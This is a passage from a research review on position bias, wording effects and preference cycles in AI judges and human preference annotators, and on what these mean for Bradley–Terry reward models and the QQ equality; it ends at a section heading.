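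However, similarity of content is a poor measure of closeness in quality, since two summaries can share nearly every word while one gets a key number wrong. The pairs were also all near-paraphrases, which left little variation to detect. The study's interpretation, that judges rely on position when they can't see a difference in quality, is plausible, but testing it directly requires an independent measure of the quality gap. The study cites earlier work by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) that found stronger position bias when the gap was smaller.

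Other results from the same experiment suggest that judges have a stable ranking despite the flips. When a judge was consistent on all three pairs among three summaries, its preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) at most 1.7% of the time. However, only 15% to 46% of triples met that condition, so the finding covers the comparisons that were easiest for the judges.

A judge may have a clear preference between two responses even when position decides every verdict. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives the example of a judge that values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. This judge always picks the first option, though it prefers b. The paper then adds random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first option's value. The judge now picks a 62.5% of the time when a comes first, and b 87.5% of the time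 when b comes first. The difference between these rates reveals its preference for b.

Yin and colleagues created similar noise by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two paint colours was better for a child's room. At temperature zero, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature one, eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour pair showed a significant preference for one colour. A judge whose choice flips when the order is swapped can therefore still have a preference between the options. The researchers chose pairs on which neither colour won consistently, so these results exaggerate how common the problem is.

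### Does the shift stay the same?

*BayesJudge* estimates a constant shift for three judges of news summaries. Its parameter β is half of b as defined here, so the table gives 2β. The counts come from 1,000 pairs, and the third column of numbers is calculated from them with the ratio rule.

| Judge | First twice | Second twice | b from the ratio | b from *BayesJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
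| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.16 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.34 | −4.70 |

All three models favour the second summary. Given two equally good summaries and no tie, the fitted values imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash would choose the second 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 99%. The simple ratio gives nearly the same estimates for the first two models, but it is very rough for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it depends on a single pair in the first column.

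*BayesJudge* assumes that b is constant, so these estimates do not show that it is. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini as the only AI judge, including the shift improved predictions of unseen summary judgments by about 0.13 on a log scale, or 14% in average predicted probability. A constant shift therefore describes that judge better than no shift, but a shift that varied from pair to pair might describe it even better.

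In the summary study, the same judges read the same pairs with the article either before or after the summaries. The ratio rule gives the following values of b.

| Judge | Article | First twice | Second twice | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | −0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | −0.78 |
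| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | −0.63 |

Moving the article reversed the direction of the shift for three of the four judges, although GPT-OSS-120b was almost balanced when the article came last. The study proposes that judges favour the summary next to the article, which holds in seven of the eight rows.

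The rule doesn't hold when the instructions change slightly. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini chose the first summary in 37.2% of its verdicts when it had to pick one. When the prompt also offered "Equal", that figure rose to 59.5%, so the judge now favoured the summary farther from the article. It chose "Equal" in only 0.5% of its verdicts, so merely offering the option reversed its bias. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which it chose the same position in both orders, changed little, from 45.9% to 42.1%, and would not have revealed the reversal on its own.

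GPT-4o-mini's results within a single prompt also test whether b is constant. If b were constant and negative, the judge could choose the first summary in both orders only when at least one verdict went against its usual answer for that order, and a repeat would probably change such a verdict. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts on a repeat, so this could happen on at most about 3% of pairs. With the article last, it chose the first summary in both orders on 10.2% of pairs. Position must therefore have pushed it towards the first summary on some pairs and towards the second on others, and its fitted b is an average over both groups.

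The general quality of the options may cause some of this variation. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin and colleagues sorted colours and job applicants' CVs into four levels of quality. For both colours and CVs, each model favoured the first option at the highest level or levels and the second option at the lower ones. With colours, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option in the top two levels, Claude 3 Haiku in the top one and Llama 3 8B in the top three. With CVs, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku favoured it only in the top level, and Llama 3 8B in the top two.

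Each colour result comes from one pair per model and level, so no individual result is strong, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be chance. If each level's direction were a coin toss, a series of four levels would switch exactly once, from "first" to "second", 3 times in 16. All six series did so, which would happen by chance about once in 23,000 attempts.

This is a more serious problem for the model than a badly estimated b. Two excellent responses can have the same Bradley–Terry reward gap as two poor ones, and a constant b can't distinguish the two pairs. The shift would have to depend on the level of the rewards as well as their difference. Otherwise, a judge with b = 2 on good pairs and b = −2 on an equal number of bad ones would pick the first response 50% of the time and look unbiased.

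Yin and colleagues suggest treating a strong lean towards the first option as a sign that both options are good. The switching point differs between models and between colours and CVs, so anyone using this sign would have to calibrate it for each case. All three models are small and date from 2024, so the pattern needs checking on current judges.

When a judge sees more than two options, position effects can take forms that a single number running from "first" to "second" cannot describe. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle of three colours from the second-lowest level. Llama 3 8B split its choices evenly between the first and last of three colours from the second-highest level.

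An estimate of b may not transfer to a different task either. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 of 1,000 pairs, but in Norman and colleagues' study it flipped on only 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs. If b were still −4.70, the judge would flip about half the time even on a pair where, without the order effect, it would favor one response at odds of 110 to 1. A flip rate of 12.3% would require most MT-Bench pairs to be more lopsided than that. Yet the judge disagreed with the human label on 17% of the pairs in which people had named a winner, so it can hardly have been that certain about most pairs.

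The two experiments used different prompts as well as different material. *BayesJudge* required a single-letter answer, while Norman and colleagues also collected the judges' reasoning. The size of the shift can change even when the task is similar. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in both the summary study and *BayesJudge*, but the implied b was −0.24 in one and −1.14 in the other. Correcting for b therefore requires estimating it with the same prompt and the same kind of responses that the judge will see in use, and even then some pairs will shift the other way.

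### Why the QQ equality does not apply

In a swapped comparison, the judge gets the same question in two separate conversations, with the order of the responses reversed. The QQ equality doesn't apply here because it constrains the answers to two questions asked in sequence.

The equality does not constrain the flip rate, even though the flip rate resembles the disagreement rate in the Clinton–Gore poll. The equality compares two tables, one for each question order, whereas the four possible results of a swap fill only one two-by-two table. Flip rates of 5% and 50% are therefore equally compatible with the equality. A judge could satisfy it on every pair of yes/no questions and still always choose the first response.

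The projection model does not predict how a judge's answers under the two orders should compare. It attributes order effects to the judge's first answer, but position bias is present before the judge has answered anything, because a prompt with A first and a prompt with B first are different texts. The model therefore has no common starting point for the two orders, just as it had none in the baseball poll, where the background stories differed.

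## Do human preference labels depend on order?

Human preference labels probably depend on order, but nobody appears to have cleanly measured the size of the effect in people comparing AI responses. A clean measurement requires randomizing the order of the responses and recording the order each annotator saw. The published figures come either from studies that lack one of these steps or from a different task.

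### A tilt towards the second response

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published human comparisons collected for training reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators compared most pairs of responses and could not choose a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair. The second response won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, while the other 22% averaged out to no preference. These figures cover about 9,000 pairs, so the 5.1-point difference is more than five times its standard error.

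The researchers suggest two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whatever they read last.

In the same paper, annotators scored each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale before choosing between the two. The second response scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and lower in 33.9%, so annotators already tended to favor it before they chose. This is consistent with a real difference in quality, but reading order could also have affected the scores.

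Most of the second response's advantage comes from weak preferences. Annotators rated the second response slightly better on 18.5% of pairs and the first slightly better on 14.8%, while stronger preferences favored the second on 23.1% and the first on 21.7%. This pattern would appear if annotators relied on order only when they could barely tell two responses apart, or if the second responses were in fact better, but only slightly.

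Wang, Bukharin and colleagues call the tilt small compared with the position bias of 25% to 75% that the MT-Bench study reported for GPT-4 and Claude. But the MT-Bench study showed the judge each pair in both orders, and the human annotators here did not see each pair both ways. A small tilt can hide a high flip rate, just as an AI judge's first-position rate can.

### Studies with random positions

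Some newer figures cannot be used to measure human position bias, although they appear to measure it. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined 27,734 comparisons from three sets of human preferences. The researchers assigned the response letters at random after people had voted. The preferred response was "Response B" about half the time, but the split would be even however strongly the original order had influenced the voters.

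*PerSo* (2026) randomized the order in which two persuaders appeared. But on most of the items that human annotators saw, the correct answer happened to come second, so how often they chose each position reflects both order bias and accuracy.

The clearest evidence of position bias in people comes from debates, where they judge which side is right rather than which response they prefer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) balanced the speaking order and found that human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, they picked the first speaker about 61% of the time and the correct side about 52%. In 72 cases where the researchers had not deliberately introduced a cognitive bias, accuracy was 75% and 32% respectively, so judges picked the first speaker about 72% of the time.

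These judges did little better than chance overall, so order could have a large influence on their choices. The order effect may be smaller when one response is clearly better. Among these judges it favours the first position, whereas the bias in the HelpSteer2 data favours the second.

### How often do people change their minds anyway?

Label changes after two responses are swapped are evidence of an order effect only if people change their labels more often than they would without the swap. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same response pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, but with such a small sample, this difference could be due to chance.

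If researchers swapped the order of the responses between two labeling sessions, a flip rate of about a third might reflect only ordinary inconsistency. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports flip rates of 24% to 53% for AI judges, but there appears to be no comparable measurement for human labelers.

### Carry-over from one item to the next

An annotator who has just read an excellent response may judge the next one more harshly. In *Exploration of Quantum Interference in Document Relevance Judgement Discrepancy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found this kind of contrast in how people judged search results. They gave 61 students two short documents for each of 15 queries, in one order or the other, and asked after each document how relevant it was.

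One query was "Mo Yan", a Chinese novelist who won the Nobel Prize. An article on the prize seemed relevant to 55% of students who read it first, but to only 30% of those who had just read about his novel *Red Sorghum*. Across the 30 documents, people tended to find a document less relevant when they had found the previous one more relevant (correlation −.53). Anchoring would have pulled the second judgment towards the first.

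Only 4 of the 30 documents individually showed a statistically significant change. The effect was smaller for topics students knew well, which suggests that experienced annotators might be less prone to it.

This kind of contrast should affect scores more than pairwise labels. If an excellent earlier response makes the next two look equally worse, the annotator will still choose the same one. An earlier item changes a pairwise label only if it affects how the annotator sees one response more than the other, for example by making them tired of long answers.

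LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, records the position of each vote within a session, and one session in its data ran to 118 votes. These records could help in studying whether voters' judgments drift, but a trend across a session could also reflect changes in the conversation. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that if a visitor continues the conversation after picking a winner, two new models take over and both receive the winning response as context, so the visitor's earlier choice affects the responses that come next.

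Fatigue and drifting standards are harder to study because they build up over many items. In search-engine evaluation, assessors judge similar documents less consistently when they see them further apart, which suggests their standards shift as they work. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for AI preference labels.

### The rater-state framework

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They propose a method for detecting this drift and a plan for a pilot, but present no data.

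They show mathematically why collecting many labels would not remove the problem. Suppose a share f of labels comes from stressed annotators, and stress raises the chance that they choose the more validating response by δ. That response's overall win rate then rises by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an evenly matched pair moves from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12.

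Training can then amplify the gap. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also shift together. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The average shift stays at fδ, but estimates of it are less precise. These values are illustrative, and the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation.

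Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that preferences for validating responses grow with exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires companies' private records, so in their pilot they instead measure the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3 8B, a small open model, on 200 prompts. They test whether their measures are reliable and whether validation rises specifically on distressing prompts.

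The pilot cannot show that annotators' stress caused any difference, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tulu. A human annotator's state could have affected those ratings only through GPT-4o's own training. A more direct test would check whether the same annotators judge similar pairs differently as a session goes on. The framework includes this test for data sets that have timestamps and annotator identifiers.

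### Do some labels record no preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't record an existing preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. In either case, an annotator who has to choose still produces a label, and it looks the same as one that reflects a considered judgment.

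The researchers used scores, not pairwise choices. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, while in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

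The researchers also sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by likely cause, and attributed 57% to raters having no preference. They judged this partly from the content, reasoning that a bare greeting gives nobody a basis for a preference, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was of this type follows largely from how they defined the type.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. With small samples of annotators, removing the highly inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, this filtering moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but the results section gives 13.19 as the gap between the two halves. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the mean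 by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat this direction as a sign that the inconsistency is not ordinary noise, but noise on a bounded scale can have the same effect. Someone who rates a dangerous prompt at random will average about 50, well below the 90 that a careful annotator might give. An annotator who rates every dangerous prompt near 100 can hardly produce a 15-point difference. If noise is the explanation, inconsistent annotators should also rate harmless prompts as more harmful than consistent annotators do.

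The best reply to the broader argument is that training doesn't need people to have stored preferences. The Bradley–Terry model uses only how often they choose one response over another. If an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, that is a usable weak preference. If nobody cares which response wins, random choices split evenly and the reward gap is zero, as it should be. Mixing random choices with considered ones shrinks the gap but does not reverse it. For example, if one label in five is a coin toss, a true winning rate of 90% appears as 82%, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

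Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be reasonable, but they object that the resulting model can't distinguish weak preferences from labels with no preference behind them, or from choices that depend on wording or display order. For pairwise labels, display order is a more serious problem than wording. If one response, or one model's responses, usually appear on the left, an indifferent annotator who always clicks left rewards them for their position. The paper recommends checking for order consistency, but its main experiments test only repetition and wording.

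### The QQ equality and the available data

Nobody appears to have tested the QQ equality on preference labels. Testing it requires two answers from each person, and a label is a single answer.

The closest precedent is the search-results experiment, in which each student judged two documents in turn. Across the 15 queries, q ranged from −.22 to .11. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a cut-off of .05 and concluded that the equality held for some queries but not others. But with about 30 students in each order, the standard error of q is about .12, so a query that satisfied the equality exactly would fail that cut-off about two-thirds of the time.

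None of the 15 values differs significantly from zero. The squares of their z values add up to about 12, and chance alone would give 15 on average, but this comparison is rough because the same students judged every query. The results are compatible with the equality, but the test was weak. The students also read a new document between the two questions, so even a clear violation would not have refuted the projection model. The model's defenders exempt the baseball poll for the same reason.

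Public preference data lack much of what a proper test of order effects needs. HelpSteer2 labels the responses as first and second, but stronger models may have appeared more often in one position. Its annotators always scored the responses before choosing between them, so the data cover only one order of those two tasks.

PRISM and PluriHarms both link ratings to individual annotators. PRISM includes some repeated items, but no one sees the same prompt twice in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these two data sets because people rarely rate the same output again in more widely used ones. The Arena 140K data contain 128,287 comparisons, but different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference data often include timestamps but don't reliably identify annotators and usually omit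 what they saw earlier.

A QQ test does not require repeated judgments, but it needs a random question order and a link between each person's two answers. None of these data sets appears to have both.

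## How do wording, rubric and competing responses change a judgment?

Wording, the layout of a scoring rubric and the other responses in view can all change an AI judge's verdict. With recent judges, rewording an instruction changes few choices between two responses but many scores on a five-point scale. Judges also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle. But much of this inconsistency comes from position bias or chance, and few cycles clearly remain when those are removed.

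### Asking whether a response is fine or problematic

A judge that calls a response toxic should answer "no" when asked whether the response is non-toxic. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI judges opposite questions like these about whether an answer was true, a text was toxic, a sentence was grammatical, or a response gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. The table shows how often five of the judges contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to both versions of a question.

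| Judge | Truth | Prohibited help | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% |

A judge that guessed at random would contradict itself half the time, so guessing can't explain a rate of 92%. A strong bias towards "yes" or "no" could explain it, because the judge would then give the same answer to both questions. The judge could also be overlooking the "non-" and treating the two questions as the same. A bias shows up in the judge's overall "yes" rate, but an overlooked "non-" might not, since the judge would say "yes" twice about toxic texts and "no" twice about harmless ones.

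Hwang and colleagues report that the Llama models leaned towards "yes" and OpenAI's models leaned towards "no", though only by about one percentage point for OpenAI's. If a developer screens responses with a judge that leans slightly towards "no", asking "Is this harmful?" will let slightly more through than asking "Is this safe?".

### Paraphrasing an instruction

A paraphrase rewords a question without changing its direction. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction. One version might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". The study also gave each judge the identical instruction twice to measure how often its answers differed even when the wording stayed the same. The table shows the additional drop in agreement when the wording changed.

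| Task | Permitted answers | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Check a statement's accuracy | yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better response | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 points |

All four losses differ significantly from zero. But models from the same company share training methods, so their results are not independent. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish only for coherence and accuracy that the loss exceeded two points, their threshold for practical importance.

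The loss is largest for coherence partly because choosing among five scores gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. Merging the scores into "high" and "low" reduced the loss to 7.4 points. Most of the ratings that changed moved by only one point. Comparisons may also be steadier because stricter wording can lower both responses' scores by similar amounts, as contrast with an earlier item can.

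These figures understate the effect on judges whose answers vary from run to run. If a judge chooses response A with probability p under one wording and q under the other, changing the wording lowers agreement by (p − q)². For example, if the new wording raises the probability of choosing A from 50% to 60%, agreement falls by only one percentage point, but the reward gap fitted to many such verdicts rises from 0 to 0.41.

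Larger models contradicted themselves less in the experiment with opposite questions, but size did not predict stability among the three Qwen3 models that received paraphrases. Larger models may be better at handling negation without being less swayed by the choice between synonyms. The two effects are easy to confuse. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one supposed paraphrase reversed the question, which inflated every judge's disagreement.

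### The order of a rubric

A scoring rubric works like a multiple-choice question whose options are the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* used ten orders of a five-point rubric, with each score appearing twice in each position, to separate a judge's preference for a score from its preference for a position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time.

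When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, a criterion's place in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest shift was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, in Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion. This is a question-order effect, because the judge has already written the earlier scores when it reaches the later ones, but the QQ equality does not cover such scores.

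Such shifts can change which response wins. The researchers had each judge score four responses to the same prompt, and compared the average scores over ten rubric orders with those over ten repeats of the usual order. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because a judge that gives nearly the same whole-number score on every repeat will often give two responses the same average. That would explain why GPT-OSS-120B's top response changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, although the model barely favoured any place in the list.

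Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect on their bias. Showing them two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that averaging over ten gave.

### Adding a third response

Suppose response A is thorough and response B is concise. A third response, C, is as concise as B but contains a mistake. C is worse than B, but it is still shorter than A. Psychologists have found that adding an option like C can make people choose B more often. They call this the attraction effect.

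This breaks a rule that the Bradley–Terry model implies when it is extended to several options:

P(choose i) = e^(r_i) / (sum of e^(r_j) over all the options j).

The odds of B against A are then e^(r_B − r_A). C's reward does not appear in this expression, so adding C should not change those odds. If A and B each win 50% of the time without C, and C wins 6% of the time when added, A and B should each fall to 47%. If B instead rises to 54% and A falls to 40%, the reward gap between them has grown from 0 to 0.30, although neither response has changed.

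The rule can fail without anyone being inconsistent. If C appeals mainly to people who would otherwise choose B, it takes more votes from B than from A. But if everyone has a fixed ranking, adding C can't raise B's share, since nobody who preferred A to B has a reason to switch to B. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), a study of cognitive biases in language models, likewise notes that no preference ordering can explain a single chooser's switch from A to B when C is added.

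*The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, by Evans, Holmes and colleagues, cites evidence of the attraction effect in people, honeybees and slime moulds. It also cites evidence that the effect is weaker with realistic options and can reverse when the layout changes. In the paper's own experiment, 49 students watched three rectangles appear one at a time and chose the largest. Two had equal areas, and the third was a slightly smaller version of one of those two, called the target.

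Without an attraction effect, the target would win half of the choices between the two equal rectangles. It won 51% overall, but about 40% when it appeared first and about 60% when its competitor did. A second experiment, with a third rectangle equally inferior to both, gave almost the same pattern. Most of the variation therefore came from the order of the rectangles, not from the third one's resemblance to the target.

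Researchers have also found the effect in older language models. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to favour a job candidate when the list included someone similar but worse. The effect depended on the qualifications, and an initial test of GPT-4 with mechanical engineers found no effect.

More recently, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories, with about 300,000 calls and found the opposite pattern. Adding a category typically moved the log-odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by 0.20 to 0.52 beyond ordinary variation, enough to turn a 50% chance into 55% to 63%. When the new category resembled the wrong answer, the wrong answer's log-odds against the right answer fell by 0.10 on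 average, whereas an attraction effect would have raised them.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the right answer's probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, though the rule predicts a fall to about 49%. The paraphrase took most of its probability from the original wording of the wrong answer. This result doesn't rule out an attraction effect in AI judges, because Jev doesn't judge responses and the added categories were not flawed copies of existing ones. Asking a separate yes/no question about each category removed the influence of the others, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

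The closest test on AI judges also concerns near-copies. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), four judges chose the best of three answers, two of them from closely related models. The near-copy drew votes mostly from the answer it resembled, which moved the log-odds between the other two answers by 0.10. This figure pools the choices over many prompts. Within a single prompt, the shift was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. Nobody appears to have published a test of the attraction effect on annotators who rank several AI responses.

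Similarity also matters when people compare only two responses. They judge near-copies on the few points where they differ, so a small advantage can decide the verdict more reliably. Bakshi and colleagues checked this in 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against other models. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were typically 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

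The same problem might affect reward models, whose training pairs often come from a single language model. Bakshi and colleagues call this a hypothesis, because a leaderboard gives each model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores each response to its own prompt. Differences between voters could also explain the leaderboard result.

### Why no reward fits a cycle

A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A without making careless mistakes. This cycle can occur when the judge ranks three responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, then prefers whichever response in each pair ranks higher on at least two of those criteria.

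| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Response A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. To reproduce these verdicts, the rewards would have to satisfy r_A > r_B, r_B > r_C and r_C > r_A. The first two give r_A > r_C, which contradicts the third. A more powerful reward model would have the same problem, because it would still give each response a single number.

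Training a Bradley–Terry model on cyclic preferences still assigns each response a single reward. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If developers collect equally many labels on each pair, the model fits best when all three rewards are equal, so it predicts 50% for every pair and captures none of the three preferences. If they label only A against B and B against C, the fitted reward gap is 1.10 for each of those pairs. The model then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, although C actually wins 75% of the time.

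A leaderboard can also depend on which models are compared. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. They used each of 20 models as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

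The ranks changed even though there was no cycle between whole models after averaging over prompts and display orders. Smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry model were enough. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so under Bradley–Terry they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of those comparisons and GPT-4o won 68%, so the two tie when GPT-4o is the baseline but not when Claude 3 Opus is. Sampling error probably also contributes to the changes in rank, since models with similar win rates easily swap places.

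### Which cycles survive?

On individual prompts, Xu and colleagues found cycles, such as a judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or similar contradictions. Across four sets of three models, the rate was 4% to 8% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of these contradictions could occur even if the judge had a consistent reward for every response.

Chance alone produces many cycles. If a judge decides each of three comparisons by coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, a rate of 25%, which is close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with A beating B 75% of the time, B beating C 75% and A beating C 90%, will produce a cycle 11% of the time when it compares each pair once. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority removes these cycles.

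Position bias creates cycles that can't be removed by repeating the comparisons in the same order. A judge that always picks the first response will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if it sees the pairs in those orders, and reversing all three orders reverses the cycle. In the constant-shift model, where position adds b to the first response's log-odds, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 3b in the original orders and −3b in the reversed ones. Averaging the two gives zero, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. A cycle that remains after balancing the orders and repeating the comparisons enough times is evidence that no single reward explains the judgments.

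Balancing the order of the responses reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44% compared with using one random order. Some contradictions remained even on prompts where all three verdicts stayed the same after a swap, so position bias was not the only cause. Such cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were rare among the *Guardian* summaries. Both checks exclude pairs whose verdict changed when the order was swapped.

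Stability across runs has to be measured separately from cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a judge could choose a new random ranking on every run without ever producing a cycle, or could repeat the same cycles every time. They measure cycles with the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are none and 0 when there are as many as possible. When three models ranked people for housing support and emergency care, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

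Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE that measures local and global inconsistency. It contains 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. Local inconsistency is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers does not reverse the verdict. Global inconsistency is the smallest number of those 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

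Local and global inconsistency overlap heavily. Six answers make 15 pairs, and each locally inconsistent pair needs at least one change, so global inconsistency is at least 15 times the local rate. Only the amount above that minimum can come from cycles that remain when the answer order is swapped. The table gives results for SAGE's hard set, in which one model wrote all six answers.

| Judge | Local inconsistency | Changes needed for those pairs alone | Changes needed in total | Remainder |
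|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.0% | 3.75 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 6.54 | 6.70 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.0% | 6.90 | 7.76 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 8.60 | 8.87 | 0.27 |
| People | 33.2% | 4.98 | 6.52 | 1.54 |

For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the remainder averages a third of a verdict per question. Since verdicts come in whole numbers, at most one question in three contained a contradiction beyond the local ones. GPT-5-Chat's remainder is smaller, but it may miss some real cycles. The model was inconsistent on 44% of pairs, and a single change can settle such a pair in either direction, which can hide a cycle that runs through it.

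The human figures are not directly comparable. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the 33% includes ordinary disagreement between annotators as well as any order effect. Combining judgments from people with different priorities can also create cycles, as combining three criteria did for a single judge.

Feng and colleagues suggest that AI judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, local inconsistency fell by 16% and global inconsistency by 11%. This result fits their explanation, but a fixed rubric could also reduce inconsistency by making verdicts less random.

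## What would a QQ test on judges or annotators tell us about the reward?

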